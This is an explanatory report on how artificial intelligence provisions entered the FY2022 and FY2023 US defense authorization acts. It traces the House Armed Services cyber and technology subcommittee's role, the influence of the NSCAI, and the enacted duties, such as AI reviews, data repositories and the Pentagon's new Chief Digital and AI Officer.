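# Artificial Intelligence in the FY2022 and FY2023 US Defense Authorization Acts and the Role of the House Armed Services Cyber and Technology Subcommittee

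## How a subcommittee gets an AI provision into the defense bill

The United States Congress sets defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The acts for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 gave the Department of Defense (DOD) duties concerning artificial intelligence: to set goals for its use, educate senior leaders, hire technical staff, share data and report back to Congress. Many of these duties began as recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that published its final report in March 2021. Members of the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and technology (CITI) added some of them to the bills. Others came from the Senate or elsewhere in the House.

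An NDAA creates and changes legal duties and authorizes sums of money for defense programs, but it does not supply the money. Separate appropriations acts provide "budget authority", the legal power to commit government funds (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). The two kinds of law can differ line by line, so *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (McGarry, 2022) treats an authorized amount as a funding target rather than a ceiling. The fiscal 2022 act authorized $768.2 billion, $25.1 billion more than President Biden had requested. Congress had by then passed such an act 61 years in a row, which makes the bill attractive to members with a proposal that might never get a vote on its own.

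### The subcommittee and the commission

In February 2021, Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, announced a new Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. In the previous Congress, a single subcommittee had handled both intelligence and emerging technology. Smith and Langevin argued in the committee's *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress* that technology needed "a more targeted focus".

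*Rules of the Committee on Armed Services for the 117th Congress* (2021), printed in the Congressional Record, gave CITI "policy and programs and accounts" for artificial intelligence, cyber security and operations, information technology, information operations, and science and technology. "Policy" means statutes, regulations and directives, while "programs and accounts" means acquisition programs and their funding lines. CITI could therefore write both rules and dollar figures for AI, but it had only policy jurisdiction over software acquisition and the electromagnetic spectrum.

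The same rules put much AI policy outside CITI's jurisdiction. The full committee kept exclusive control over DOD organization and acquisition policy. The Readiness subcommittee handled the civilian workforce, and the Military Personnel subcommittee handled military education. As written, the rules therefore excluded from CITI's share of the bill any proposal to reorganize the Pentagon's AI offices, hire civilian data scientists or teach officers about machine learning. Many of the NSCAI's proposals were of this kind.

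Langevin chaired CITI in both years, but the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, changed. Breaking Defense's *Ranking Member, House Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems (CITI)* (2021) lists Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, in the post in April 2021. In May, House Republicans removed Liz Cheney as conference chair and elected Stefanik, and Inside Defense reported that Mike Rogers, the committee's top Republican, gave the CITI post to Jim Banks of Indiana. Banks held it when CITI approved its part of the fiscal 2022 bill on July 28, 2021, according to MeriTalk, and still held it in June 2022. Stefanik kept working with Langevin on AI amendments, but she was no longer ranking member when the subcommittee wrote either bill.

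Langevin and Stefanik's partnership on AI went back to the founding of the NSCAI. On March 20, 2018, Stefanik introduced *H.R. 5356* (2018), a stand-alone bill to create the commission. It became law as a provision of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which President Trump signed that August. The American Institute of Physics' news service, AIP, called Stefanik, who then chaired the Emerging Threats and Capabilities Subcommittee, the key lawmaker behind the provision. Langevin's office credited the two of them jointly in a 2021 statement archived by Vote Smart. In its *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary*, the Senate Armed Services Committee said that it had established the commission itself. These accounts can all be true, since the provision passed through both chambers, but they show why claims of credit for anything in an NDAA should be treated with caution.

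Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the commission. Its final report ran to 756 pages and made hundreds of recommendations for DOD, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). Schmidt and Work set the overall aim in the NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, which said that DOD and the intelligence agencies "must be AI-ready" by 2025. They wanted Pentagon leaders who would build shared technical infrastructure and connect AI experiments to military operations. Langevin and Stefanik took up recommendations on subjects ranging from DOD's AI workforce to getting commercial technology to troops faster.

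The NSCAI's *Final Report* gave its main recommendations in sixteen chapters, and its "Blueprints for Action" broke them into steps for particular agencies. The commission also supplied draft executive orders for the president and draft legislative text that a member or staffer in either chamber of Congress could copy into a bill.

### From the first draft to the House floor

The yearly cycle begins with the president's budget request, when DOD also starts sending Congress its own legislative proposals. After hearings, each House subcommittee chair issues a "mark", a draft of the sections and funding recommendations within the subcommittee's jurisdiction. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY23 NDAA CITI Subcommittee Mark* follows the usual layout of a summary, then bill language, then "directive report language", which are instructions to officials that will appear in the committee's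 report but not in the law. Subcommittee members vote to send the mark to the full committee. The chair has the most influence at this stage, because an idea the chair leaves out usually disappears without a public record unless a member revives it later as an amendment.

Matters that belong to no subcommittee go into the chair's mark, which was Smith's in both years. It covers general defense policy, acquisition policy, and the organization and management of DOD. A provision about who should run AI in the Pentagon would normally start there, so the decision to include it was Smith's, not Langevin's.

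The full committee then debates all the marks together and votes on amendments. According to Mac Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the committee, the session usually lasts twelve to twenty hours, is entirely open to the public, and normally ends in a lopsided vote. An amendment can fail for procedural reasons. If it touches another committee's jurisdiction, the sponsor typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. If it adds money, the sponsor has often had to name a cut elsewhere. Amendments that nobody opposes can pass together, or "en bloc", in a single vote.

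In 2021 Langevin and Stefanik offered eleven amendments drawn from the NSCAI's work at the full committee stage, and the committee adopted them by voice vote. Langevin, the lead sponsor, chaired CITI, but the amendments were not part of the CITI mark. Because the committee used a voice vote, there is no record of how each member voted.

Any House member may file a floor amendment, but only those that the Rules Committee "makes in order" can be debated. The Rules Committee has sometimes allowed hundreds, many of which then pass as a group. Floor amendments can change the bill but not the Armed Services Committee's report, so directive report language is settled before the bill leaves that committee.

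### The Senate's bill and the final text

The Senate Armed Services Committee writes its own bill at about the same time, mostly in private. In both years, the full committee and five of its seven subcommittees met in closed session. Outsiders can read the resulting bill but can seldom tell which senator asked for a given section.

The Senate did not pass its version in either year. In November 2021 Jack Reed, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, offered a modified version of the committee's text on the floor as a substitute for the House bill, but an attempt to end debate failed by 45 votes to 51. Reed offered a similar substitute in October 2022, which also did not reach a final vote. The two chambers would normally appoint a conference committee, a joint group of members who settle the differences between their bills. With no Senate-passed bill to work from, the leaders of the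 two Armed Services committees negotiated informally, starting from the House bill and Reed's substitute. They then put the agreed text into an unrelated bill that was already moving between the chambers, so the original House bill is not the one that became law.

The dates and votes below come from McGarry for fiscal 2022 and from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA* (2022) for the following year.

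| Stage | Fiscal 2022 act | Fiscal 2023 act |
|---|---|---|
| House subcommittees finish their marks | July 28–29, 2021 | June 8–9, 2022 |
| House committee approves its bill | H.R. 4350, September 2, 2021, 57–2 | H.R. 7900, June 23, 2022, 57–1 |
| House passes its bill | September 23, 2021, 316–113 | July 14, 2022, 329–101 |
| Senate committee approves its bill | S. 2792, July 21, 2021, 23–3 | S. 4543, June 16, 2022, 23–3 |
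| Committees release the negotiated text | December 7, 2021 | December 6, 2022 |
| House approves the negotiated text | S. 1605, December 7, 2021, 363–70 | H.R. 7776, December 8, 2022, 350–80 |
| Senate approves it | December 15, 2021, 88–11 | December 15, 2022, 83–11 |
| President signs | December 27, 2021 (Public Law 117-81) | December 23, 2022 (Public Law 117-263) |

In 2021 the House voted on the defense bill the same day the text was released, so the negotiators' changes to AI provisions were in practice final.

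The negotiators could substantially change House provisions or drop them. The joint explanatory statement for 2021, printed in the Congressional Record as *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2021), lists their choices section by section. One House section would have required the Secretary of Defense to write a strategy for putting autonomous maneuver into major weapon systems by fiscal 2025. The negotiators reduced this to a report on software that keeps systems working where satellite navigation fails. They dropped another House section, on a test network for quantum computers.

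### What each kind of text can compel

A section of the enacted law binds DOD, but it creates a duty only where it uses the word "shall"; "may" gives DOD a power it can choose not to use. For example, the House's 2021 proposal for a pilot program on data libraries for training AI models would have authorized the Secretary of Defense to run the program but not required it.

Directive report language is weaker. It tells a named official to do something by a set date, usually to brief the committee or send it a study. A companion Congressional Research Service guide, also titled *Defense Primer* (2025), describes it as "not legally binding" but adds that officials generally treat it as a mandate and respond. They have good reason to, because the same committee writes another bill the next year.

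The joint explanatory statement also contains instructions, but they are not law. Both acts give the statement the same standing as one from a formal conference committee, which makes it an authoritative guide to what the negotiators meant. Negotiators sometimes use it to keep part of a proposal they have removed from the bill. In 2021, they dropped a House section requiring an Air Force briefing on how it certifies aircraft, but wrote in the statement that they still expected the Air Force to give the briefing.

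Authorizing a sum does not require anyone to spend it, and DOD cannot spend it until an appropriations act provides the money. The amounts are in the funding tables at the back of the authorization act. In 2021, negotiators removed several House sections that added money for particular projects and referred readers to those tables instead, so a missing section does not prove that the money was refused. Finding out requires checking the line in the table and then the matching line in the appropriations act.

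### Tracing a provision to its source

1. Find the section in the public law. Note who must act, whether the verb is "shall" or "may", and the deadline.
2. Look up the same section number in the joint explanatory statement. The entry gives the old House and Senate section numbers, which often differ from the final one, and shows whose text the negotiators used and whether they amended it.
3. Open the earlier bill at the old number. On the House side, compare the subcommittee marks, the bill as the committee reported it and the bill as the House passed it. Text already in the CITI mark came through CITI. Text that first appears in the reported bill came from the chair's mark or a committee amendment, and text that first appears in the passed bill came from the floor.
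4. Identify the sponsor from the list of amendments for that stage, and compare the sponsor's wording with the enacted wording.

For fiscal 2022, the statement numbers Reed's Senate substitute 3876, whereas McGarry has 3867. The digits look transposed, so a search may need both numbers.

Section 226 of the fiscal 2022 act, on reviewing possible uses of AI and setting performance measures for them, shows why the third and fourth steps are necessary. Both the House (section 5206) and the Senate (section 214) had provisions on this subject, and the negotiators adopted the Senate's text with technical changes. Someone who found only the House section would wrongly credit the House. The negotiators' summary of the Senate version includes a review of skill gaps in fields such as software engineering and data science, and a report to Congress within 120 days of the main review. Their summary of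 the House version mentions neither. Section 227, on opening a DOD software platform to commercial AI companies, had no House counterpart, while section 232, on data repositories for AI, came only from the House.

Two sections with nearly the same title, like the two versions of section 226, may both come from the NSCAI's draft text, without one chamber having copied the other. The commission had offered that text to all of Congress, and the Senate committee wrote in its summary that its bill carried out a number of the commission's recommendations. In such a case, the explanatory statement can show whose wording became law, but not who had the idea first.

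## What the FY2022 act required and where it came from

CITI's own draft for fiscal 2022, approved in July 2021, contained very little about AI. The bill text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 4350—FY22 National Defense Authorization Bill* covered weapons testing, small-business technology, old computer systems, the electromagnetic spectrum and college scholarships. One section let the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, expand its work in new regions and listed "autonomy" among the technologies the unit could promote. That section, though hardly an AI policy, became law as section 213.

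AI appeared mainly in the report language. The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, had to brief the committee by January 15, 2022, on a new internal body for AI infrastructure and cybersecurity, including the body's plans for data. DOD's Chief Information Officer had until February 1, 2022, to explain how the department would build common data standards and check that its components followed them. The committee wrote that it was "unclear" how DOD planned to carry out its 2020 data strategy.

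The jurisdiction rules partly explain why the mark contained so little on AI, since workforce, education and organization belonged to others. But AI policy and programs were CITI's own subject, so Langevin could have put more into the mark. Most of his AI proposals came instead as amendments when the full committee met in September.

### The eleven amendments

Langevin's statement on the eleven amendments he offered with Stefanik, archived by Vote Smart, identifies only three. Log 1455 (log numbers are the committee's filing numbers) revised the National Defense Science and Technology Strategy, which Congress had first required in the fiscal 2019 act. Log 1468 required a plan for competing with adversaries over information and public opinion, including their use of AI to spread "malign information". The third, listed without a log number, would create a chief digital recruiting officer.

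Other candidates are in a package of 36 CITI amendments that the U.S. House of Representatives published as "en bloc #1". Langevin sponsored ten of the 36, but some of his plainly have nothing to do with the NSCAI, such as a request for a briefing on cooling high-energy lasers. The package includes log 1468 but not log 1455, so the eleven were not all in the same package. Stefanik's name doesn't help to identify them either, because the package lists Langevin as the only sponsor of his items.

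A provision's place in the bill is a better clue to its origin. Langevin's three AI-related provisions in the package are all marked for insertion in title LII. The House bill's title LII also included the revised science strategy, a review of AI uses, a requirement to answer the NSCAI's recommendations, and a five-year pilot program for moving new technology into production. The committee's report, reproduced on the federal contracting website Wifcon, calls the pilot the "Warfighter Innovation Transition Project". The pilot fits Langevin's description of an amendment to get commercial technology to troops, but the match does not prove who sponsored it.

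| Proposal | Form | Evidence that it was one of the eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Revised science and technology strategy (log 1455) | Bill text | Langevin's statement gives the log number |
| Plan to compete in the information environment (log 1468) | Bill text | Langevin's statement gives the log number |
| Chief digital recruiting officer | Bill text | Langevin's statement describes it |
| Short course for senior civilians (log 1474) | Bill text | Langevin sponsored it for title LII |
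| Digital ecosystem plan (log 1470) | Bill text | Langevin sponsored it for title LII |
| AI review and metrics (House section 5206) | Bill text | Subject and place in title LII; sponsor unconfirmed |
| Warfighter technology pilot (House section 5207) | Bill text | Fits Langevin's description; sponsor unconfirmed |
| Reports on NSCAI recommendations (House section 5209) | Bill text | Subject and place in title LII; sponsor unconfirmed |
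| Review of the technical and AI workforce (log 1453) | Report language | Langevin sponsored it, and it cites the NSCAI's final report |

That makes three certain and six likely. Log 1453 required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to brief the committee by March 31, 2022, and submit a report afterward. The audit would cover how DOD planned for, hired, trained and kept people with technical and AI skills.

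Two more Langevin items, both report language, are weaker candidates because neither mentions the commission. In Log 1452, the committee asked the JAIC's director for a briefing by February 1, 2022, on GAMECHANGER, an AI tool for searching the Pentagon's millions of pages of policy. It wanted to know whether the tool should become a "program of record", an established program with its own place in the budget. In Log 1454, the committee asked for a report on faster software contracts, drawing on a 2019 study by a different advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board.

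### The duties in the final act

The deadlines below run from December 27, 2021, when President Biden signed the act.

| Section | Responsible official | Duty | Deadline | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 | Secretary of Defense, with other named officials | Review possible uses of AI and set performance objectives and metrics | June 25, 2022; report to Congress within 120 days of finishing the review | Senate section 214 |
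| 227 | Secretary of Defense | Make it easier to buy from AI companies through the Joint Common Foundation | Briefing by April 26, 2022 | Senate section 215 |
| 228 | Secretary of Defense | Educate senior leaders about emerging technologies | Start by December 27, 2023; report by December 27, 2024 | Senate section 216 |
| 232 | Secretary of Defense, through the Chief Data Officer and JAIC director | Optional pilot program on data repositories; mandatory briefing | Briefing by September 23, 2022 | House section 229 |
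| 247 | Secretary of Defense | Respond to each NSCAI recommendation about DOD | Yearly reports and briefings until December 27, 2023 | House section 5209 |
| 909 | Secretary of Defense | Name a chief digital recruiting officer | September 23, 2022; first briefing by December 27, 2022 | Langevin amendment proposed the post |
| 1531 | Secretary of Defense, through a working group | Plan the computing infrastructure needed for AI | Working group by February 25, 2022; status report by June 25, 2022; plan by December 27, 2022 | Shares wording with log 1470 |

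A related provision, Section 1118, concerned the official job categories for digital work. The duty fell outside DOD because the Office of Personnel Management sets those categories for the whole civil service.

### Langevin's short course and section 228

Log 1474 gave the Secretary of Defense one year to create a short course on emerging technologies for senior civilian executives, taught on a two-year cycle. At least 20 percent of those executives had to pass in the first year, and a further 10 percent each year after that until the total reached 80 percent, which would have been in the seventh year.

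This became section 5208 of the House bill. The Senate's section 216 covered senior military leaders as well as civilians and required a report to Congress within three years. The negotiators took the Senate's version, according to the joint explanatory statement in the Congressional Record.

According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, the enacted section requires the program to start within two years and to become mandatory within five for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives. If the five years also run from enactment, the second deadline is December 27, 2026.

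The enacted program covered more people than Langevin's course and aimed to train all of them, but DOD had twice as long to start it. Neither the explanatory statement nor Stanford HAI's summary mentions yearly pass rates. Under Langevin's text, Congress could have compared the pass rate with the legal requirement every year, whereas section 228's main checkpoint before attendance becomes mandatory is the three-year report.

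The Senate is unlikely to have taken the idea from Langevin's amendment, because the Senate committee approved its bill on July 21, 2021, and the drafting stamp on log 1474 is dated August 31. Both chambers more likely worked from the NSCAI's proposals.

The U.S. Code's *Short course on emerging technologies for senior officials* later set out a similar course for the State Department, with its start date counted from December 23, 2022. It has the same pass rates, starting at 20 percent for the first year and rising to 80 percent, but the Secretary of State "should" meet them, where Langevin had written "shall".

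### Langevin's digital ecosystem plan and section 1531

The resemblance is much closer here. Log 1470 gave the Secretary of Defense a year to determine what investments DOD needed for a "modern, robust digital ecosystem". The plan had to total the money and staff needed to carry out seven existing DOD strategies and initiatives, on subjects such as data, cloud computing, software and the networking of military forces. It also had to cover what DOD needed to build, test, deploy and update AI applications.

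ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 1531*, part of an online archive of AI laws, lists the same seven documents in the same order. The instruction that introduces them is nearly word for word the same, as is the list of technical problems to solve, which runs from common interfaces and authentication to hardware and data infrastructure. Both texts also require a governance structure and allow one year for the plan. They share too much wording to have been drafted independently.

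Section 1531 as enacted, however, adds a good deal to Log 1470, which was mainly a costing exercise. It calls for a plan to build the infrastructure and for early working versions of it. It also creates a working group drawn from ten sets of offices, including the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer's office and the research agency DARPA. The Chief Information Officer chairs the group unless the Secretary picks someone else. The Secretary must also assemble department-wide data sets in six areas, including budgets, logistics and health care.

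One change weakened Congress's position. Langevin's text required the Secretary to send the finished plan to the defense committees within seven days. Section 1531 requires only a report on the plan's status, due on June 25, 2022, six months before the plan. DOD could therefore comply with the section without ever sending the plan to Congress, though the committees could still ask for it.

The shared wording establishes a common source but not that Langevin wrote it, since drafters in either chamber could have taken the same passages from NSCAI text. The explanatory statement's entry for section 1531 should show which chamber contributed the working group, and its entries for sections 909 and 1118 should show which chamber contributed their final wording.

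### What came from the Senate

The Senate also supplied the two sections that dealt most directly with how DOD would adopt AI, 226 and 227.

The enacted text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 226*, divides the work among several officials. The heads of the military departments had to find gaps in software, data science and AI skills and set hiring and training goals to fill them. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to assess the use of AI in wargames and exercises. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment was responsible for logistics, and the Comptroller for business functions such as human resources, budgeting and real estate. The Secretary of Defense had to assess spending on AI research and testing.

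Each official had to set objectives and a way of measuring progress, but the section contains no numerical targets, so DOD could set easy goals and still obey the law. Congress guarded against this by requiring the Secretary to disclose the goals in the report, along with the findings. If DOD finished the review on the last permitted day, the report was due by October 23, 2022.

The negotiators described their changes to the Senate text as technical, and a comparison supports this with one small exception. The enacted list of skills to be reviewed omits knowledge management, which the negotiators had included in their summary of the Senate version.

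Section 227 concerned the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for developing AI, which was meant to save each part of DOD from building or buying its own. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 227* shows that the Secretary had to change the program so that parts of DOD could contract more easily with leading commercial AI companies. The Secretary also had to increase the number of companies eligible to take part. The obstacles named in the section included security clearances, cybersecurity rules and the approval software needs before it can run on DOD networks.

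Wherever practicable, purchases were to follow part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers buying commercial products and services. The section set no target or deadline for making more companies eligible, and its only requirement with a date was the April briefing.

### What came from the House

Section 247 is the clearest example of a House provision about the NSCAI that reached the final act. It required the Secretary of Defense to state whether the department would carry out each of the commission's recommendations concerning DOD. If so, the Secretary had to provide a timeline, a plan and an account of any extra resources or legal powers needed. The Secretary could instead reject a recommendation as inadvisable or unworkable, or reply that DOD was already carrying it out, but had to justify either answer.

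The House version would have required a report every year with no end date, "biannual" briefings for two years, and a separate list of related programs and funding with each budget request. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* limits the reports to two years and requires one briefing a year, which must include the funding figures. The explanatory statement mentions a change to the briefings but not the new time limit on the reports. The time limit matters more, since many of the recommendations would take longer than two years to carry out.

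Log 1455 also reached the final act, as section 211. Langevin's statement described a strategy revised every four years, with near-term and longer-term goals and attention to ethical use. The House text tied each revision to the National Defense Strategy. The Senate had no similar provision, and the negotiators kept the House version but changed some of the strategy's required contents. Of the amendments confirmed to be among the eleven, this one has the most complete record from filing to law.

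The provision for a recruiting officer became section 909. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 909* places the officer in the personnel under secretary's office, reporting to DOD's Chief Human Capital Officer. The officer's job is to identify the digital skills DOD's civilian workforce lacks and recruit people who have them, using scholarships and, where the law allows, bonuses. The officer must also help train human resources staff to use DOD's faster hiring powers. The role does not cover military recruiting.

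The requirement to have such an officer expired on September 30, 2025. The expiry clause does not cover the yearly briefings, so the law still requires them from an officer DOD no longer has to employ.

It is easy to credit the wrong people for section 232, the data repositories pilot. Defense One's *Lawmakers Push DOD to Share its Data* (2021) reported that Senators Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill in November 2021 for a pilot program on libraries of DOD data. After Biden signed the defense act, Portman announced that their legislation had become law, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Bipartisan AI Advancement Legislation Enacted Together With FY 2022 NDAA*.

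The policy was the senators' own, but the text came through the House, which had passed its bill on September 23, weeks before the senators introduced theirs. Defense One mentioned companion text in the House, so the two efforts were probably coordinated. The senators may well have helped keep the section in the bill during negotiations, but public documents would not show that.

Under the enacted text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 232*, the Secretary "may" set up repositories of DOD data and let suitable companies and public bodies use them to develop AI. If the Secretary did so, the data had to be labeled and organized so that DOD could compare different AI models on a common basis, and the repositories had to include tools for finding labeling errors and gaps in the data. The September 2022 briefing was mandatory either way, and it had to include reasons if DOD decided against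 the pilot.

### Money and discarded proposals

Congress also tied a $315 million increase in research funding partly to the NSCAI's recommendations, so the figure does not show how much was meant for AI.

The negotiators scaled back some proposals and dropped others. Jim Banks, CITI's senior Republican, had proposed the autonomous maneuver strategy (log 1011 in the 36-item package), which the negotiators reduced to section 246's report on navigation software. They also dropped a House statement of support for the Army's work on machine learning and 3D printing.

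The negotiators removed a Senate proposal on whether DOD's data analysis systems could work together from the bill, but they directed the Chief Data Officer to brief Congress on the subject by October 1, 2022. The briefing had to include a plan for letting several analysis platforms use data from across the department.

The most important technical workforce provision left out of the act was probably House section 6446. It would have had the Secretary of Defense select foreign scientists and technical experts and recommend them to the Secretary of Homeland Security for special immigrant status. The Senate had no equivalent provision. In the explanatory statement, the negotiators praised the role of skilled immigrants in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program and encouraged DOD to find a way to sponsor visas, but did not give it the power to do so. They asked the Under Secretary for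 Research and Engineering for a briefing by October 1, 2022, on how DOD could already employ foreign experts and what further options Congress might consider.

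## What the FY2023 act required after the Pentagon reorganized its AI offices

The House approved the final text of the fiscal 2022 act on December 7, 2021. The next day, the Pentagon issued a memorandum creating the position of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), with authority over the JAIC. The act, which President Biden signed on December 27, gave duties to the JAIC's director although DOD had already decided to place the JAIC under the CDAO. Congress corrected this in the fiscal 2023 act and also added new duties.

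### The new office

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in the memorandum that DOD had made progress with data and AI but needed "stronger alignment and synchronization". According to *Pentagon Shakes Up AI*, the new officer would report directly to Hicks from February 1, 2022, and oversee the JAIC, the Office of the Chief Data Officer and the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists). The CDAO's account also lists the data analysis platform Advana.

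In a follow-up memorandum, Hicks left the department's Chief Information Officer in charge of core computing infrastructure, with the CDAO helping to set requirements. GovCIO Media's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer* lists the Chief Information Officer among those who would report to the CDAO. This looks like a mistake for the Chief Data Officer, since the same article describes the Chief Information Officer and the CDAO as working side by side.

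Accounts differ on when the JAIC ended. DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO absorbed it in early 2022, while Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022) gives June. The dates probably refer to two stages of the same handover, because the CDAO began work in February but Hicks did not expect it to be fully operating until the summer.

John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, also ran the new office at first. A CITI hearing record from the House Armed Services Committee lists Sherman under both titles, alongside Margie Palmieri, the CDAO's principal deputy. Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, became the first permanent chief later in 2022.

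### Laws that named the wrong official

DOD can reorganize many of its offices by memorandum, but only Congress can change a statute, and at least nine provisions of law named the JAIC or its director. Some imposed duties, such as the section 226 review of AI uses, which a secretary of defense could easily assign to another official. Others gave the director powers, including special authority to hire leading scientists and engineers and authority to buy technology for the center. Once the director's position no longer existed, it was less clear who could lawfully use those powers.

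U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 212* (2022) amends the earlier provisions individually, replacing the JAIC's director with "the official designated under section 238(b)" of the fiscal 2019 act. That section had provided for the Secretary to designate a senior official with principal responsibility for AI. A final clause in Section 212 applies the same substitution to every mention of the JAIC in any federal law, regulation or other document.

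This gives the powers to whichever official is designated as responsible for AI, so Congress does not have to amend each statute again if a later secretary moves that responsibility to another office. But sections 1513 and 1554 of the same act name the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer without defining the title or linking it to section 238(b), and section 212's final clause covers only references to the JAIC. Another reorganization could therefore raise the same question about those two sections.

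Section 212 also required the Secretary to assign AI roles to other officials, covering work from research to operational use. These officials had to include the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, and at least one official in each military department. Congress kept the JAIC's board of advisors for the new office and extended the board's term by two years, to September 30, 2026. It also moved the end date for twice-yearly reports on the central AI office from 2023 to 2026.

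### The data repositories become mandatory

The most important change in section 212 turned an optional pilot program on data repositories, from the fiscal 2022 act, into a requirement. The wording went from "may" to "shall", so the Secretary must now establish repositories of DOD data useful for developing AI and let suitable public and private organizations use them. Congress also struck the word "pilot" from the title. The change is easy to miss because the House committee's summary described its version of the section as making "technical changes", and the negotiators used almost the same words.

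A briefing was due by July 1, 2023, on which kinds of data were feasible and advisable to include in the repositories and how far the work had progressed. Congress set no opening date or minimum size for the repositories. The Secretary also decides which organizations are suitable, so DOD could meet the only deadline, the one for the briefing, with very little data to share.

The House committee drafted this change, which made the repositories compulsory, in June 2022. It did not wait for DOD's briefing on the original pilot, which was due that September.

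Alexandra Seymour, a former DOD official then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that the repositories would especially help smaller companies. She argued that without relevant data, a startup struggles to train a model well enough to show that it suits a military task.

### Who wrote section 212

According to the joint explanatory statement in the Congressional Record, the House (section 211) and the Senate (section 238) both had provisions on this subject. The negotiators adopted the Senate's with a "modifying amendment".

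The wording suggests that the House contributed more than that implies. The House text first appeared in Adam Smith's chair's mark, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7900—FY23 National Defense Authorization Bill*, which has the same title as CITI's mark. Its passage on data repositories matches the enacted one word for word, including the July 2023 date. The enacted section also uses the House section's title, which refers to a "senior official", whereas the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY23 NDAA Bill Report* titles section 238 "Clarification of role of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer".

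Some parts changed after the chair's mark. Smith's draft would have kept the JAIC's director in section 226 and added the new official as an alternative, but the final act removed the director. Smith's draft also lacked the provisions on the board of advisors. DOD, which had the most to gain from the change, may have supplied a common starting text to both chambers, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

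CITI's staff may also have been involved. Smith's section on the AI official has log number 74863, and three sections in the CITI mark are numbered 74861, 74865 and 74867. The close numbers are only weak evidence that the same people filed all four. If they did, the text could have started with CITI and moved to the chair's mark because the full committee had jurisdiction over DOD organization.

### What CITI asked for

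CITI's mark, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7900—FY23 National Defense Authorization Bill* of June 2022, again had little on AI in its bill text. Its ten sections covered subjects such as biological manufacturing, Navy patents, weapons testing and software delivery. Two mentioned the CDAO in passing. One would have required a yearly report, prepared in consultation with the CDAO, on how quickly DOD delivers software. The other called for a review of the Cyber Excepted Service, a separate personnel system for civilian cyber staff, including whether CDAO employees should be eligible to join it.

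Unlike sections 1513 and 1554, the software section provided that if nobody held the title of CDAO, the duty would pass to whichever official in the Secretary's office had primary responsibility for digital and AI matters.

As in 2021, CITI put most of its AI requests into report language:

| Subject | Who had to respond | What CITI wanted | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force 59 | Chief of Naval Operations | Briefing on staffing, budget and use by other fleets | December 23, 2022 |
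| Joint command and control | Secretary of Defense | Report listing projects, costs, schedules and gaps | December 30, 2022 |
| Testing of AI models | Secretary of Defense | Briefing on standardized, independent testing | January 1, 2023 |
| Commercial data labeling | CDAO | Report on using labeled data and data infrastructure from nontraditional contractors | March 1, 2023 |
| Joint command and control | Comptroller General | Briefing on first findings, with a report to follow | March 31, 2023 |
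| AI education | Secretary of Defense | Report on carrying out the education strategy | April 1, 2023 |

The committee made the testing request because it was worried about slow progress as well as safety. It was "concerned by the low number of AI models" that DOD had developed and put into operational use. It asked how the department managed the risks of AI models, whether it could automate their testing, and whether it planned more simulation of real-world conditions.

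The education request followed up on the fiscal 2020 act, in which Congress had told DOD to write a strategy for teaching service members about AI, from software coding to AI's effects on military doctrine. CITI asked how far DOD had carried out the strategy and whether it included the department's ethical principles for AI.

CITI was more enthusiastic about Task Force 59, which the Navy set up under its Fifth Fleet in September 2021 to experiment with AI and unmanned systems. The committee wanted the Navy to fund the unit fully, expand its work and consider placing technical staff in it. Dates in report language do not depend on when the bill becomes law, and the Task Force 59 briefing was due the day Biden signed the act.

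### Making the services' systems work together

The Comptroller General's review covered Joint All-Domain Command and Control, DOD's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. CITI complained that each service had its own project and that it was unclear what troops would receive, when, or at what cost.

Smith's chair's mark proposed to give the CDAO part of the job. Under House section 212, which is separate from section 212 of the final act, the Secretary would direct the CDAO to:

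- ask the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) and the Joint Staff where incompatible systems were causing problems;
- give them money to develop or buy software that connects those systems without changing the hardware or existing software;
- find and field suitable software that already existed, and fund further research;
- support exercises and help the services adopt what worked.

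The committee wanted to link the services' "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and recommended an extra $45 million for the software. DOD would have had to brief the House committee within 180 days of enactment and then report to Congress every six months for three years.

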